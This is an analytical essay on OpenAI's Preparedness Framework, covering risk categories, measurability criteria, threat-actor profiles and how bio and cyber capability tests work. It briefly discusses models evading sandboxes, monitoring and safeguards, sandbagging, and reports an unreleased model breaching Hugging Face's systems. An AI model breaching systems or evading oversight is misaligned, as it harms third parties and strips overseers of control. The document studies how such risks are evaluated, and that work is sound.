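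OpenAI argues that cybersecurity risk is plausible because a model could remove the bottlenecks that now limit malicious hacking, which would upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It adds that a model that could act for long periods and get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring might stop the company from tracking any of the other risks. On severity, OpenAI states that finding and exploiting flaws in all software could lead to catastrophe, including through the hacking of military or industrial systems, but it doesn't estimate the deaths or the cost. A long failure of a power grid or a payment system could presumably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

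Cybersecurity also seems measurable. In April 2025 OpenAI said it had mature evaluations in its tracked categories, and the case of its model Astra partly supports this. In early August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, the higher of its two thresholds. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it decided that Astra had reached that threshold. The tests were good enough to change a decision, but for more than three weeks OpenAI could not tell whether Astra had reached the threshold.

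OpenAI does not explicitly argue that cybersecurity meets the remaining two criteria. It probably counts as net new because automation would allow more attacks, at lower cost, by people with less skill. Cyberattacks can also meet the speed criterion, since shutting down a hospital's systems has an immediate effect even if engineers can restore them later. The slow theft of secrets fits less well, but OpenAI needs only one scenario that fits.

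Nuclear weapons easily meet the criteria for severity and speed, but OpenAI moved them to a research category. It cited the obstacles to building a working weapon and said that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

OpenAI doesn't name the criterion that nuclear weapons fail. The remark about classified study suggests that it is "measurable", since a tester with no access to real designs may not know whether a model's answer would help anyone build a weapon. The physical barriers count more against "plausible" and "net new", because a model adds little if the builder has no fissile material. If measurement is the main obstacle, officials with security clearance could run the tests, and OpenAI could then track the category. Better tests of a model's knowledge wouldn't give OpenAI a reason to track it if the main obstacle is materials, until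 models could help someone obtain them. OpenAI's description of the category includes help with gaining access to a nuclear threat as well as developing one.

OpenAI builds safeguards that stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about weapons, and it evaluates how well the models refuse. These evaluations measure a model's propensity to refuse, so a model could pass them and still know a great deal about weapons. Mowshowitz, who objects to much of the 2025 framework, accepts the change for nuclear weapons because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the CBRN threats. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included nuclear and radiological threats under CBRN but repeated nearly the same reasoning. The upper two of its three CBRN tiers specifically mention only biological and chemical threats.

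### The dispute over persuasion

In 2023 persuasion was one of the four categories OpenAI tracked. In the definition Mowshowitz quotes in his review, a model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping the category. It believes many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It also said that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI said it would continue to study persuasive abilities outside the framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter.

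OpenAI's mention of severe harm suggests that persuasion did not meet the severity criterion. Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground in the same document for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI has not published an assessment of persuasion against each criterion.

Persuasion could lead to severe harm. Someone could use a model to hold personal conversations with very large numbers of voters, or to provoke violence between groups, and people could die as a result. But many other causes lie between a false belief and a death, so it would be difficult to attribute thousands of deaths to a model's arguments. This may be why OpenAI thought the harm did not meet its definition. Persuasion fits the "net new" criterion better. Propaganda is ancient, but no campaign in 2021 could afford to hold a patient, individual conversation with each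 of a million people.

Persuasion is also easier to measure than several of the capabilities that OpenAI kept in its framework. Researchers can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation, or observe what they do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

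These results came out fourteen months after OpenAI's decision. They are strong evidence that persuasion can be tested and that models are better than average at it. The comparison with skilled professionals also strengthens the case that the capability is new. The results don't settle how severe the harm could be, because donating is a small step compared with giving up a political loyalty or joining an attack. OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and an experiment on donations may not do that.

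The disagreement over remedies is harder to settle. OpenAI relies on social solutions, which assumes that society can notice manipulation and correct it. Mowshowitz replies that people might be unable to undo persuasion because the model would have persuaded them not to, for example by convincing them that it was not especially persuasive. He believes the problem begins well below the old Critical level. His argument is strong if a model can reach the people who would have to respond and keep them convinced, but weaker if many people stay outside its influence or if those who disagree have equally persuasive models. To judge which is more likely, researchers would need to know how long the effects last and how well they withstand opposing arguments.

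Google DeepMind's threshold, by contrast, covers a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in identified high-stakes contexts, and that could reasonably result in additional "expected harm at severe scale" (Flynn and colleagues). Expected harm usually means harm weighted by its probability. On that reading, a model could qualify by making a disaster somewhat more likely, even if nobody could trace particular deaths to the model. Flynn and colleagues say that the threshold builds on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. Google DeepMind presumably thought it could measure the capability well enough to start, although it labels the threshold exploratory in its current framework. The announcement does not address OpenAI's claim that society is better placed to respond than a developer.

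OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but not in its Preparedness Framework. This is consistent, because the first sets a much lower bar for severe harm, close to California's. The company describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no tiers for it, though it sets three for each of the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is partly right, because an influence operation can consist of thousands of messages that look harmless one by one. But monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer see how most people use it.

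The 2026 results make Google DeepMind's choice look better. Under an exploratory threshold, a company must keep measuring the capability, and it loses little if manipulation turns out to be manageable. OpenAI could keep its view that society should provide most of the remedies and still measure persuasion before each release.

### Whether a capability must be measurable

The argument for OpenAI's "measurable" criterion is that a threshold can't trigger any action if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Suppose a company promises to stop development when a model becomes able to undermine democracy, but has no test for this. Employees who want to release the model will argue that it can't do so, worried colleagues will argue that it can, and the promise won't help them decide. The company could avoid the dispute by treating every model as over the threshold, or none, but then the threshold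 would serve no purpose. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the company had kept its promise.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), developers most often define their biological thresholds by capability. The Forum says that thresholds defined by risk would be more direct but harder to measure.

The argument against the criterion is that a grave risk may stay off the list because nobody has built a test for it. Whether a test exists depends on how much work people have put in, which is a poor guide to danger. The list can make this worse, because companies have more reason to pay for tests of the capabilities they have listed. An unlisted capability therefore gets fewer tests, and the lack of tests keeps it off the list. OpenAI's wording reduces the problem a little, because it requires only that the company *can* construct or adopt a test.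 But researchers may have to try for years before they know whether a good test is possible for a capability such as evading oversight.

Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that a company will fail if it defends only against dangers it can describe in detail, above all when the danger is an autonomous AI system. In 2023 OpenAI had a workstream for "unknown unknowns", or risks nobody had yet identified. The 2025 framework no longer mentions it. Instead, OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. Mowshowitz is right that waiting for new information is different from assigning people to look for it. But his complaint is weaker as an objection to the criterion itself, because no company can write a threshold for a danger it has not identified. Unknown dangers call for a search and general precautions, neither of which requires an entry on a list.

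A test can also detect a capability too late. OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement is a fivefold acceleration that continues for several months, for example one model generation every four weeks. Mowshowitz calculates that about three generations would pass between reaching the threshold and noticing it, and probably at least four, since each new model would help build the next. He says he has heard that the indicator is only a backstop to the leading one. Still, a capability can satisfy the criterion as written even if its test leaves no time to act.

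A developer can sometimes act without a precise measurement. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Ruling out a capability is often easier than measuring it. For instance, a model that can't copy a file to another machine can't spread across the internet, and a tester doesn't need a realistic simulation to know this. Easy tests like this one can clear weaker models, while stronger models get extra safeguards until someone builds a better test. The method fails when nobody can name a simple step that the dangerous capability depends on, because developers then couldn't rule the capability out for any model. Where such a step exists, a company could list a grave danger well before it had a good test for it. OpenAI's criterion would be easier to defend if it required only that testers could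 show when a model clearly lacked the capability.

### What a research category obliges OpenAI to do

OpenAI's research categories partly address the worry about unmeasured dangers. They cover capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. For each one, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on rigorous tests, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also promises to review the latest research periodically. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then considers whether the evidence is enough to recommend a change to the company's practices or the framework.

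OpenAI commits to studying the dangers in its research categories. It does not promise to measure them before every major release, as it does for tracked categories, and sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. A worrying result would not automatically delay a model. OpenAI also sets no deadline for building a test or for deciding whether to track a category or drop it. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

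The framework has a response for each research category, and some of these would have practical effects. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI would require a report on its safeguards against a misaligned model if a model reached High or Critical in any tracked category. If testers found that such a model was able or inclined to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's argument for those safeguards would have to hold up despite this. For autonomous replication, the only response is to make it a tracked category, and OpenAI does not specify what evidence would be enough. OpenAI calls all of these responses "potential", so they are not promises. Even the rules for tracked categories leave a good deal open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI generally does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

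Research categories let the framework include a danger before a test for it exists, and they commit OpenAI to working on one. They offer less protection until then, and a model may acquire the capability in that time. Mowshowitz thought that by April 2025 autonomous replication no longer belonged in a research category, because results from RepliBench, a new benchmark, suggested to him that models were already close to being capable of it.

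OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is also harder to explain because research categories exist. A capability that fails the five criteria can still be a research category, as nuclear weapons are. Persuasion seems to qualify too, unless OpenAI believes persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, which the company has not claimed. OpenAI already planned to study persuasion, so listing it as a research category would have added little work beyond a threat model and periodic reviews.

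In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI adopted a precaution that does not depend on any category. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework OpenAI was rewriting dated back to 2023. OpenAI announced that it would monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its existing model Sol. The monitoring looks for unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Since the trigger appears to be a model's overall capability, OpenAI can apply this precaution without first building a test for sandbagging or for undermining safeguards.

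## From a listed capability to a testable threshold

Categories such as "biology" and "cybersecurity" are too broad to test directly. A developer that lists one must still decide who would use the capability, what harm they would try to cause, and how much help from a model would be too much. A tester can produce a score without those decisions, but nobody will be able to tell from it how dangerous the model is.

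### Four levels between a category and a score

Political scientists have long had the same difficulty with words like "democracy", which some scholars treat as a matter of degree and others as something a country either has or lacks. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels, from such a word to the score a researcher gives a country. OpenAI's biology entry fits these levels.

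| Level | What it contains | Biology in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | All the meanings people attach to a word | The category "biological and chemical" |
| Precise definition | The meaning that a particular researcher adopts | The threat model and its threshold: enough help for a novice to create a known threat |
| Instrument | A procedure that produces scores | A set of virology questions, or a trial with novices |
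| Score | The result for one case | One model's percentage of correct answers, or the difference between two groups of novices |

Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid when people can meaningfully interpret the score in terms of the concept's precise definition. They treat disputes about the broad concept as important but separate. For example, two virologists could agree that a trial with novices is a good test of OpenAI's threshold and still disagree about whether novices are the people to worry about.

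Researchers can also work back up the levels, fixing the instrument or even rewriting the definition when a score looks strange. Adcock and Collier add that a one-sentence definition is rarely enough, and that researchers should justify their definition by its purpose instead of insisting that it is the only possible meaning of the word.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) applied these levels to generative AI in *Position*. They argue that machine-learning researchers often seem to jump from the broad concept straight to the instrument. In one of their examples, mathematical reasoning, the MATH benchmark's designers had problem-solving ability in mind, while FrontierMath's were interested in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could improve on one benchmark and barely change on the other, and without a definition of mathematical reasoning, nobody could tell whether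 the results conflict.

Wallach and colleagues expect a definition to explain how the concept connects to things people can observe. By that standard, OpenAI's biology threshold is incomplete. It specifies the novice, the tools to compare against and the outcome, but it attaches no number to "meaningful" assistance. Someone has to decide whether a few more successful novices would be enough or the number would have to double. If the person who designs the test makes that choice, a biosecurity specialist who knows little about machine learning may never notice it. This is one reason Wallach and colleagues want the definition settled separately, where people with other expertise can challenge it.

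They also answer the objection that today's evaluations are flawed but work well enough, arguing that this stops being true as companies deploy AI more widely. The reply is especially strong for dangerous capabilities, because a developer cannot wait for real attacks to check whether its scores predicted them.

### The actor and the obstacle

To turn a category into a threshold, an analyst must name the actor, the harm, the steps that lead to it, the step that currently stops the actor, and how the model would change that step. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compares the actor's progress toward the harm to climbing a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible, and the actor's knowledge, money, materials and staff are rungs already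 in place. A model can add some of the missing rungs. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

Suppose the novice in OpenAI's biology threshold keeps failing in the laboratory and can't tell why. A suitable test would then measure whether novices recover from failures more often when they can use the model.

Developers often describe the attacker vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' safety policies. Magic, an AI developer, gave one of the fuller descriptions, of an attacker at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Other companies wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia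 described no attacker at all for weapons or hacking.

Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. His worked examples are a radicalised graduate researcher and a small criminal group. The same tiers could describe a novice and a state weapons programme roughly as follows.

| Attribute | Novice | State weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into an existing interface | Changes a model's weights directly |
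| Knowledge of the field | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Has complete mastery and can innovate |
| Organisation | Works alone | Has at least 100 people and keeps its knowledge when staff leave |
| Infrastructure | Uses what anyone can get | Runs large, purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time | One to six months | More than six months |

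Suppose a model scores as well as an expert on questions about failed experiments. The state programme already employs such experts, so the model mainly saves it time. The novice may never have had access to an expert, so the model's help could keep them from giving up, although they would still lack a proper laboratory. A model that is good at planning large-scale production adds more risk when the state programme uses it, because only the state has a factory.

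Nuclear weapons are a clearer case. An ordinary person has no fissile material, so a model's explanations add almost nothing to their ability to build a weapon. But David Allison and Stephen Herzog, whose research CSIS cites, argue that AI could lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. A high score on a nuclear engineering test might therefore matter for a few governments and hardly anyone else.

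Zhang's attributes also affect how testers should run a test. They can count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts or any of 100, and the second rule gives higher scores. Zhang asks which rule better reflects an attacker's time and money. A well-funded group with six months can make 100 attempts, while someone acting on impulse probably can't.

The tiers rest on limited evidence. Zhang based the money tiers mainly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, and the time tiers partly on 272 terrorism cases with usable dates. For hacking, he used the time intruders spent inside a network before someone detected them, which he acknowledges is a different phase of an attack from planning. The taxonomy also covers only what actors are able to do. Two people with the same profile may differ in whether they would attempt an attack, so an analyst can't use a profile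 to estimate how many attempts to expect.

### Why the hardest step matters most

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the analyst needs to find the step that stops the actor. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a novice without a model has a 0.5 chance of completing the first, then 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing the attack is the product:

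0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0144, or 1.44%

Suppose the first step is finding and understanding published information, and a model raises the chance of success there to 0.9:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0259, or 2.59%

Another model leaves the first step alone but helps with the fourth, which is difficult practical work, and raises the chance there from 0.1 to 0.4:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0576, or 5.76%

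The improvement at the first step is larger in percentage points, 40 against 30, but it makes the whole attack only 1.8 times as likely to succeed, while the improvement at the fourth step makes it four times as likely. Perfect help with the first step could at most double the overall chance, to 2.88%, while perfect help with the fourth could raise it tenfold.

A test of the first step alone can therefore mislead testers, who are likely to start there because written knowledge is relatively easy to test. They may see success at that step rise from 50% to 90% and raise the alarm, although the chance of a completed attack has risen by only about one percentage point. Or they may make the more dangerous mistake of seeing no change and being reassured, when the model has become useful at the fourth step.

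Two studies that CSIS describes may illustrate this. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage process. Help with the written part may not have been enough for the practical part. But the trial doesn't rule out a modest effect, and models have improved considerably since then.

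The steps are seldom independent in practice, because people who are good at one kind of laboratory work tend to be good at others. In the extreme case, everyone who can complete the fourth step can also complete the other four. One novice in ten can do the fourth step, so 10% complete the attack instead of 1.44%, even though the success rate at each step is unchanged. The model that helps only with the first step then makes no difference, because the people it helps still fail at the fourth. At the opposite extreme, nobody who can do the first step can do the fourth, and the overall chance of success is zero.

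Testers can avoid assuming the steps are independent by measuring each step only among the people who completed all the earlier ones. Multiplying those rates gives the correct overall success rate however the steps are related. But few people reach the last steps. With the numbers above, of 1,000 novices who start, 180 would reach the fourth step and about 18 the fifth. Testers could save effort by letting new participants start at the fourth step with the earlier work done for them, but the result may not apply to people who completed the earlier steps themselves.

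Actors can also retry a failed step. If a novice can attempt the fourth step ten times, and each try has an independent 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The whole attack then succeeds 9.4% of the time without help from a model. A model that raises the chance per try to 0.4 brings this to 14.3%. The model therefore makes an attacker with ten tries about 1.5 times as likely to succeed, compared with four times for an attacker with only one try.

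### How Google DeepMind built its cyber tests

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind broke cyberattacks into steps and chose tests to match. The researchers started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. They also used a database of major incidents and detailed accounts of past break-ins. From these sources they chose seven typical attack patterns, including phishing and malware, based on how common each was, how much damage it could do and how much an attacker might gain from AI.

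The researchers divided attacks into seven stages, following a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from studying the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. To find out which stages were costly, they recruited ten offensive security experts from Google and gave them thirteen historical attacks. For each stage, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI, giving ranges and stating their confidence. Two experts estimated each of seven attacks and compared their reasoning. One expert estimated each of the other six and received anonymous feedback from a second. The researchers then converted the days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

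Preparing the tools for an attack was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Studying the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. The averages depend heavily on single cases. The last stage cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without SolarWinds, an espionage campaign from 2020.

The researchers used 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Each challenge tested at least one skill that matters at a bottleneck, and the model succeeded if it found a hidden piece of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well out of date, solved 11 of the 50. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and similar skills, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws.

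The model did best at skills that Rodriguez and colleagues connect mainly with two late stages of an attack, keeping a foothold in a system and controlling it remotely. According to the expert survey, those stages together took less than 10% of an average attack's resources, so fully automating both would save the attacker little. But most attacks could still fail at a stage that takes few resources, for example because defenders notice the intruder. The survey measured effort, while the five-step calculation uses chances of success, so they could give different bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues single out evasion as an area that earlier evaluations had neglected.

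The bottlenecks also depend on the attacker's skill. The experts imagined a competent Google employee, and a beginner might get stuck at a stage that such an employee would finish in an afternoon. The records of AI use are similarly limited, since they cover only known groups using Google's Gemini.

Rodriguez and colleagues planned to turn the test results into a score for how much time and money a model saves an attacker. They published success rates and a chart of possible savings by attack stage, but no estimate in days or dollars. Their method is still much better than choosing whatever hacking puzzles are available, because it gives a reason for each test. But it still takes judgement to infer from a solved challenge that an attack would be easier.

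### Three forms of threshold

This kind of analysis is supposed to produce a threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two types. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if a developer released the model without extra safeguards. A deployment threshold concerns whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework are of the first type, but they take several forms, and a tester has to observe something different for each.

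In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice, so the tester has to compare people who have the model with people who don't. The comparison group should use only tools available in 2021, which is hard to arrange now that ordinary search engines give AI-generated answers. If the group uses today's internet, it also gets some help from AI, and the test understates how much the model adds to 2021 tools.

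Companies also compare their models with different baselines. According to the Forum's June 2025 survey, Microsoft used currently available tools, including AI models that anyone can download, while Anthropic initially assessed its models against a 2023 baseline. A new model that is no better than one that anyone can already download adds nothing by Microsoft's standard, but possibly a great deal by OpenAI's.

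A second kind of threshold is based on a task that the model completes without a human. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is met when a model with tools can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. Testing for this requires realistic copies of the systems, a way to check that the attack worked, and a record of every time a person stepped in. It doesn't require a comparison group or a baseline year. The attacker's skill also matters much less, because someone who can only type a request could start the attack.

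The tester still has to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts as human intervention, such as whether restarting a crashed program counts. A model can also cross one form of threshold without the other. It might teach a novice very well but still be too unreliable to finish a long task alone.

The third form concerns the speed of research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. A tester has to observe a whole organisation over time and estimate how much it would have achieved without the model. This is difficult because the company may also have hired more people or bought more computing power, and there is no identical company without the model to compare it with.

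Testers could assign individual tasks at random to researchers with and without the model. This would measure the speed-up on those tasks quite well, but faster tasks don't always mean faster research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that programming takes half the time of a project and a model makes it ten times faster. The other half still takes as long as before, so the project takes 55% of its original time and is only about 1.8 times faster overall. To make research five times faster by speeding up programming alone, programming would have to take up at least 80% of the time, however fast the model made it.

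### From test scores to expected harm

None of these thresholds states how many people a model is likely to harm. Quantitative risk models try to estimate this. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, is among the groups that have built models linking test scores to expected harm. The basic calculation is simple:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

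Suppose, again with invented numbers, that novices attempt the five-step attack 20 times a year and that each success kills 1,000 people. Without a model, the chance of success is 1.44% and the expected harm is 288 deaths a year. If a model raises the chance of completing the fourth step from 0.1 to 0.4, the expected harm rises to 1,152 deaths a year. To estimate this harm from a test score, the analyst needs a rule for converting scores into chances of success, such as "a model that solves 60% of the troubleshooting questions raises the chance of completing the fourth step to 0.4".

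Critics object that nearly all of these inputs are expert guesses, so a figure like 1,152 deaths looks far more precise than it is. Analysts in nuclear engineering often have records of how frequently a component has failed, but severe AI risks have little such history. Small errors also compound. If an expert overestimates each of the five chances by a tenth, their product is 61% too high. If there are two attempts a year instead of 20, the expected harm is a tenth of the estimate.

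The main argument for building such models anyway is that the alternative also involves guesses. A committee deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous has to assume something about how many people would try an attack and where they would fail, whether or not it writes the assumptions down. Writing them down lets a specialist challenge one without disputing the whole conclusion. Analysts can also take some care with the guesses, as Google DeepMind did when it asked for ranges and a second opinion. This makes careless errors less likely, but it can't correct a belief that all the experts share.

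Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the totals. In the example, the better model quadruples expected harm whether there are two attempts a year or 20, and whether each success kills 100 people or 1,000, as long as the model doesn't change those numbers. It could increase the number of attempts, because an easier attack might attract more people. The fourfold increase comes entirely from the rule that converts a test score into a better chance of success at the fourth step. Researchers can estimate that rule by watching people attempt a safe version of the step with models that have different scores.

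## What capability tests measure

Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities in four main ways. They give a model a set of questions, have it carry out tasks as an agent (a model that acts through software tools), ask experts to probe it, or run controlled trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

| Instrument | Input | Scoring | Cost | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
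| Question set | The same fixed questions for every model | A program or another model compares the answers with a key | Days at most | How much the model knows, compared with other models or with experts |
| Agent task | A goal, some tools and a closed computer environment | A program usually checks whether the model reached the goal | Days, plus the work of building the environment | Whether the model can do that task without a person |
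| Expert probing | Whatever the expert decides to ask | The expert's judgement, sometimes guided by a marking scheme | Days to weeks of specialists' time | That the model can do what the expert saw it do |
| Controlled trial | A task for people, some of whom have the model | The difference in success between the groups | Weeks or months, with many participants | How much the model helps people like these with a task like this |

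The resources these tests require roughly match estimates the Frontier Model Forum gave in April 2025. The Forum described realistic trials as extremely resource intensive and doubted that developers could run one for every model. Most published results therefore come from tests that require fewer resources.

Biology is the best case for comparing kinds of capability tests, because researchers have used several of them to study whether AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The results seem to conflict. Models score more than twice as high as virologists on a difficult exam, and non-experts write feasible laboratory plans more often with a model than without one. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with models were no more likely to finish the work than novices without them.

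### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The original version has 322 questions, many with images. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

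Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer scores for the company's Beam model and twelve other models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version of the test. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. Downloadable models now seem to know more practical virology than o3 did, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because o3 also had to interpret images.

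The experts' score of 22% is surprisingly low largely because of how the test is scored. In the format that Reflection AI used, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets the point only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose every question had five statements and people judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 74% of the statements would score 0.74⁵, or about 22%, while someone who was right about 89% would score 0.89⁵, or about 56%. On these assumptions, a model with two and a half times the experts' score would make fewer than half as many mistakes but be only 15 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

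The format of the questions can also change how far apart two models look. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a private biology test with two parts. On questions with a single right answer, Code World Model scored 69.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 71.8%, a gap of about two points. On questions with several right answers, they scored 28.7% and 40.7%, a gap of twelve points. The two parts contain different questions, so the format may not explain all of the change in the gap.

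A model can lose points over trivial formatting. The software that Reflection AI used shows models an answer template, with a placeholder starting with a dollar sign where the letters of the chosen options belong. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software would have treated those answers as missing if the testers hadn't removed it.

A high VCT score is good evidence that a model knows a lot about laboratory virology, but not that a beginner could ask it the right question or use the answer. Reflection AI warns that the test does not directly measure laboratory work or how much a model improves a person's results.

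### Tasks for agents

In an agent task, the model has to do something instead of answering a question. Meta gave its Code World Model, which writes software, 40 public hacking challenges and two basic tools for running commands and programs. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt, and solved ten of the 40 at least once.

A model that scores zero on a whole task may still be able to do much of it. Meta had four models try to break into ten practice machines. The testers told the models which kinds of weakness to expect, and when a model failed at a step, they gave it the answer so it could try the next one. No model fully compromised a machine, but on average the models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps. An attacker wouldn't have this help, but one with a little skill might be able to supply the missing steps.

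Reflection AI used agent tasks in biology too. In one, a model has to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make, and a program checks the design in four ways. Beam passed on 23 of 28 completed attempts. The result shows that the model can do this design work without human help, but not that a supplier would accept the order or that anyone could use the pieces in a laboratory.

Evaluators often describe agent tasks by how long they take a human, which gives scores on very different tasks a common scale. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, does this for its hacking tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that human experts were timed completing just over a third of these tasks. For the rest, UK AISI used experts' estimates, which it says could be too high or too low. It also notes that some tasks that are quick for humans are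 hard for AI, and some slow ones are easy.

### Expert probing

Question sets and agent tasks cover only what their designers thought of. An expert who probes a model can follow up a surprising answer, combine the model with other tools, or try an approach a real attacker might take. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of expert probing when a model gains an ability that the usual benchmarks don't cover, such as a new way of helping with laboratory work.

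If an expert gets a model to produce a dangerous and correct answer, that shows the model can produce it. Failing to get one is much weaker evidence that the model can't. If an expert asks 50 questions and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), even if the questions were a random sample of what attackers would ask. Because the expert chose the questions instead of sampling them at random, the real uncertainty is larger.

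Skilled testers can also overestimate the danger from novices. A virologist knows which details to ask for and notices when an answer is wrong. A beginner may do neither, so a virologist's session with the model is better evidence of what a trained attacker could get from it than of what a novice could.

### Trials with people

Trials measure uplift directly. In a UK AISI study that CSIS describes, a model gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus.

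Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect of multiplying them by 4.7 depends on how many people succeed without a model. If 1% do, the success rate rises to about 4.5%. If 10% do, it rises to about 34%, which is 3.4 times as many people. If half do, it rises to about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. The news outlet Transformer, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, reported the result as "almost five times more likely", which is close to correct only if very few people succeed without a model.

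*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance, using safe materials, on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and attended 37 on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours.

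The comparison was unusually well controlled. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results, and only four of its members reported occasionally using AI. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result.

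The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to conclude that the models hindered people, since two more completions in the model group would have reversed it.

The models seem to have helped more with parts of the work. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of those steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate.

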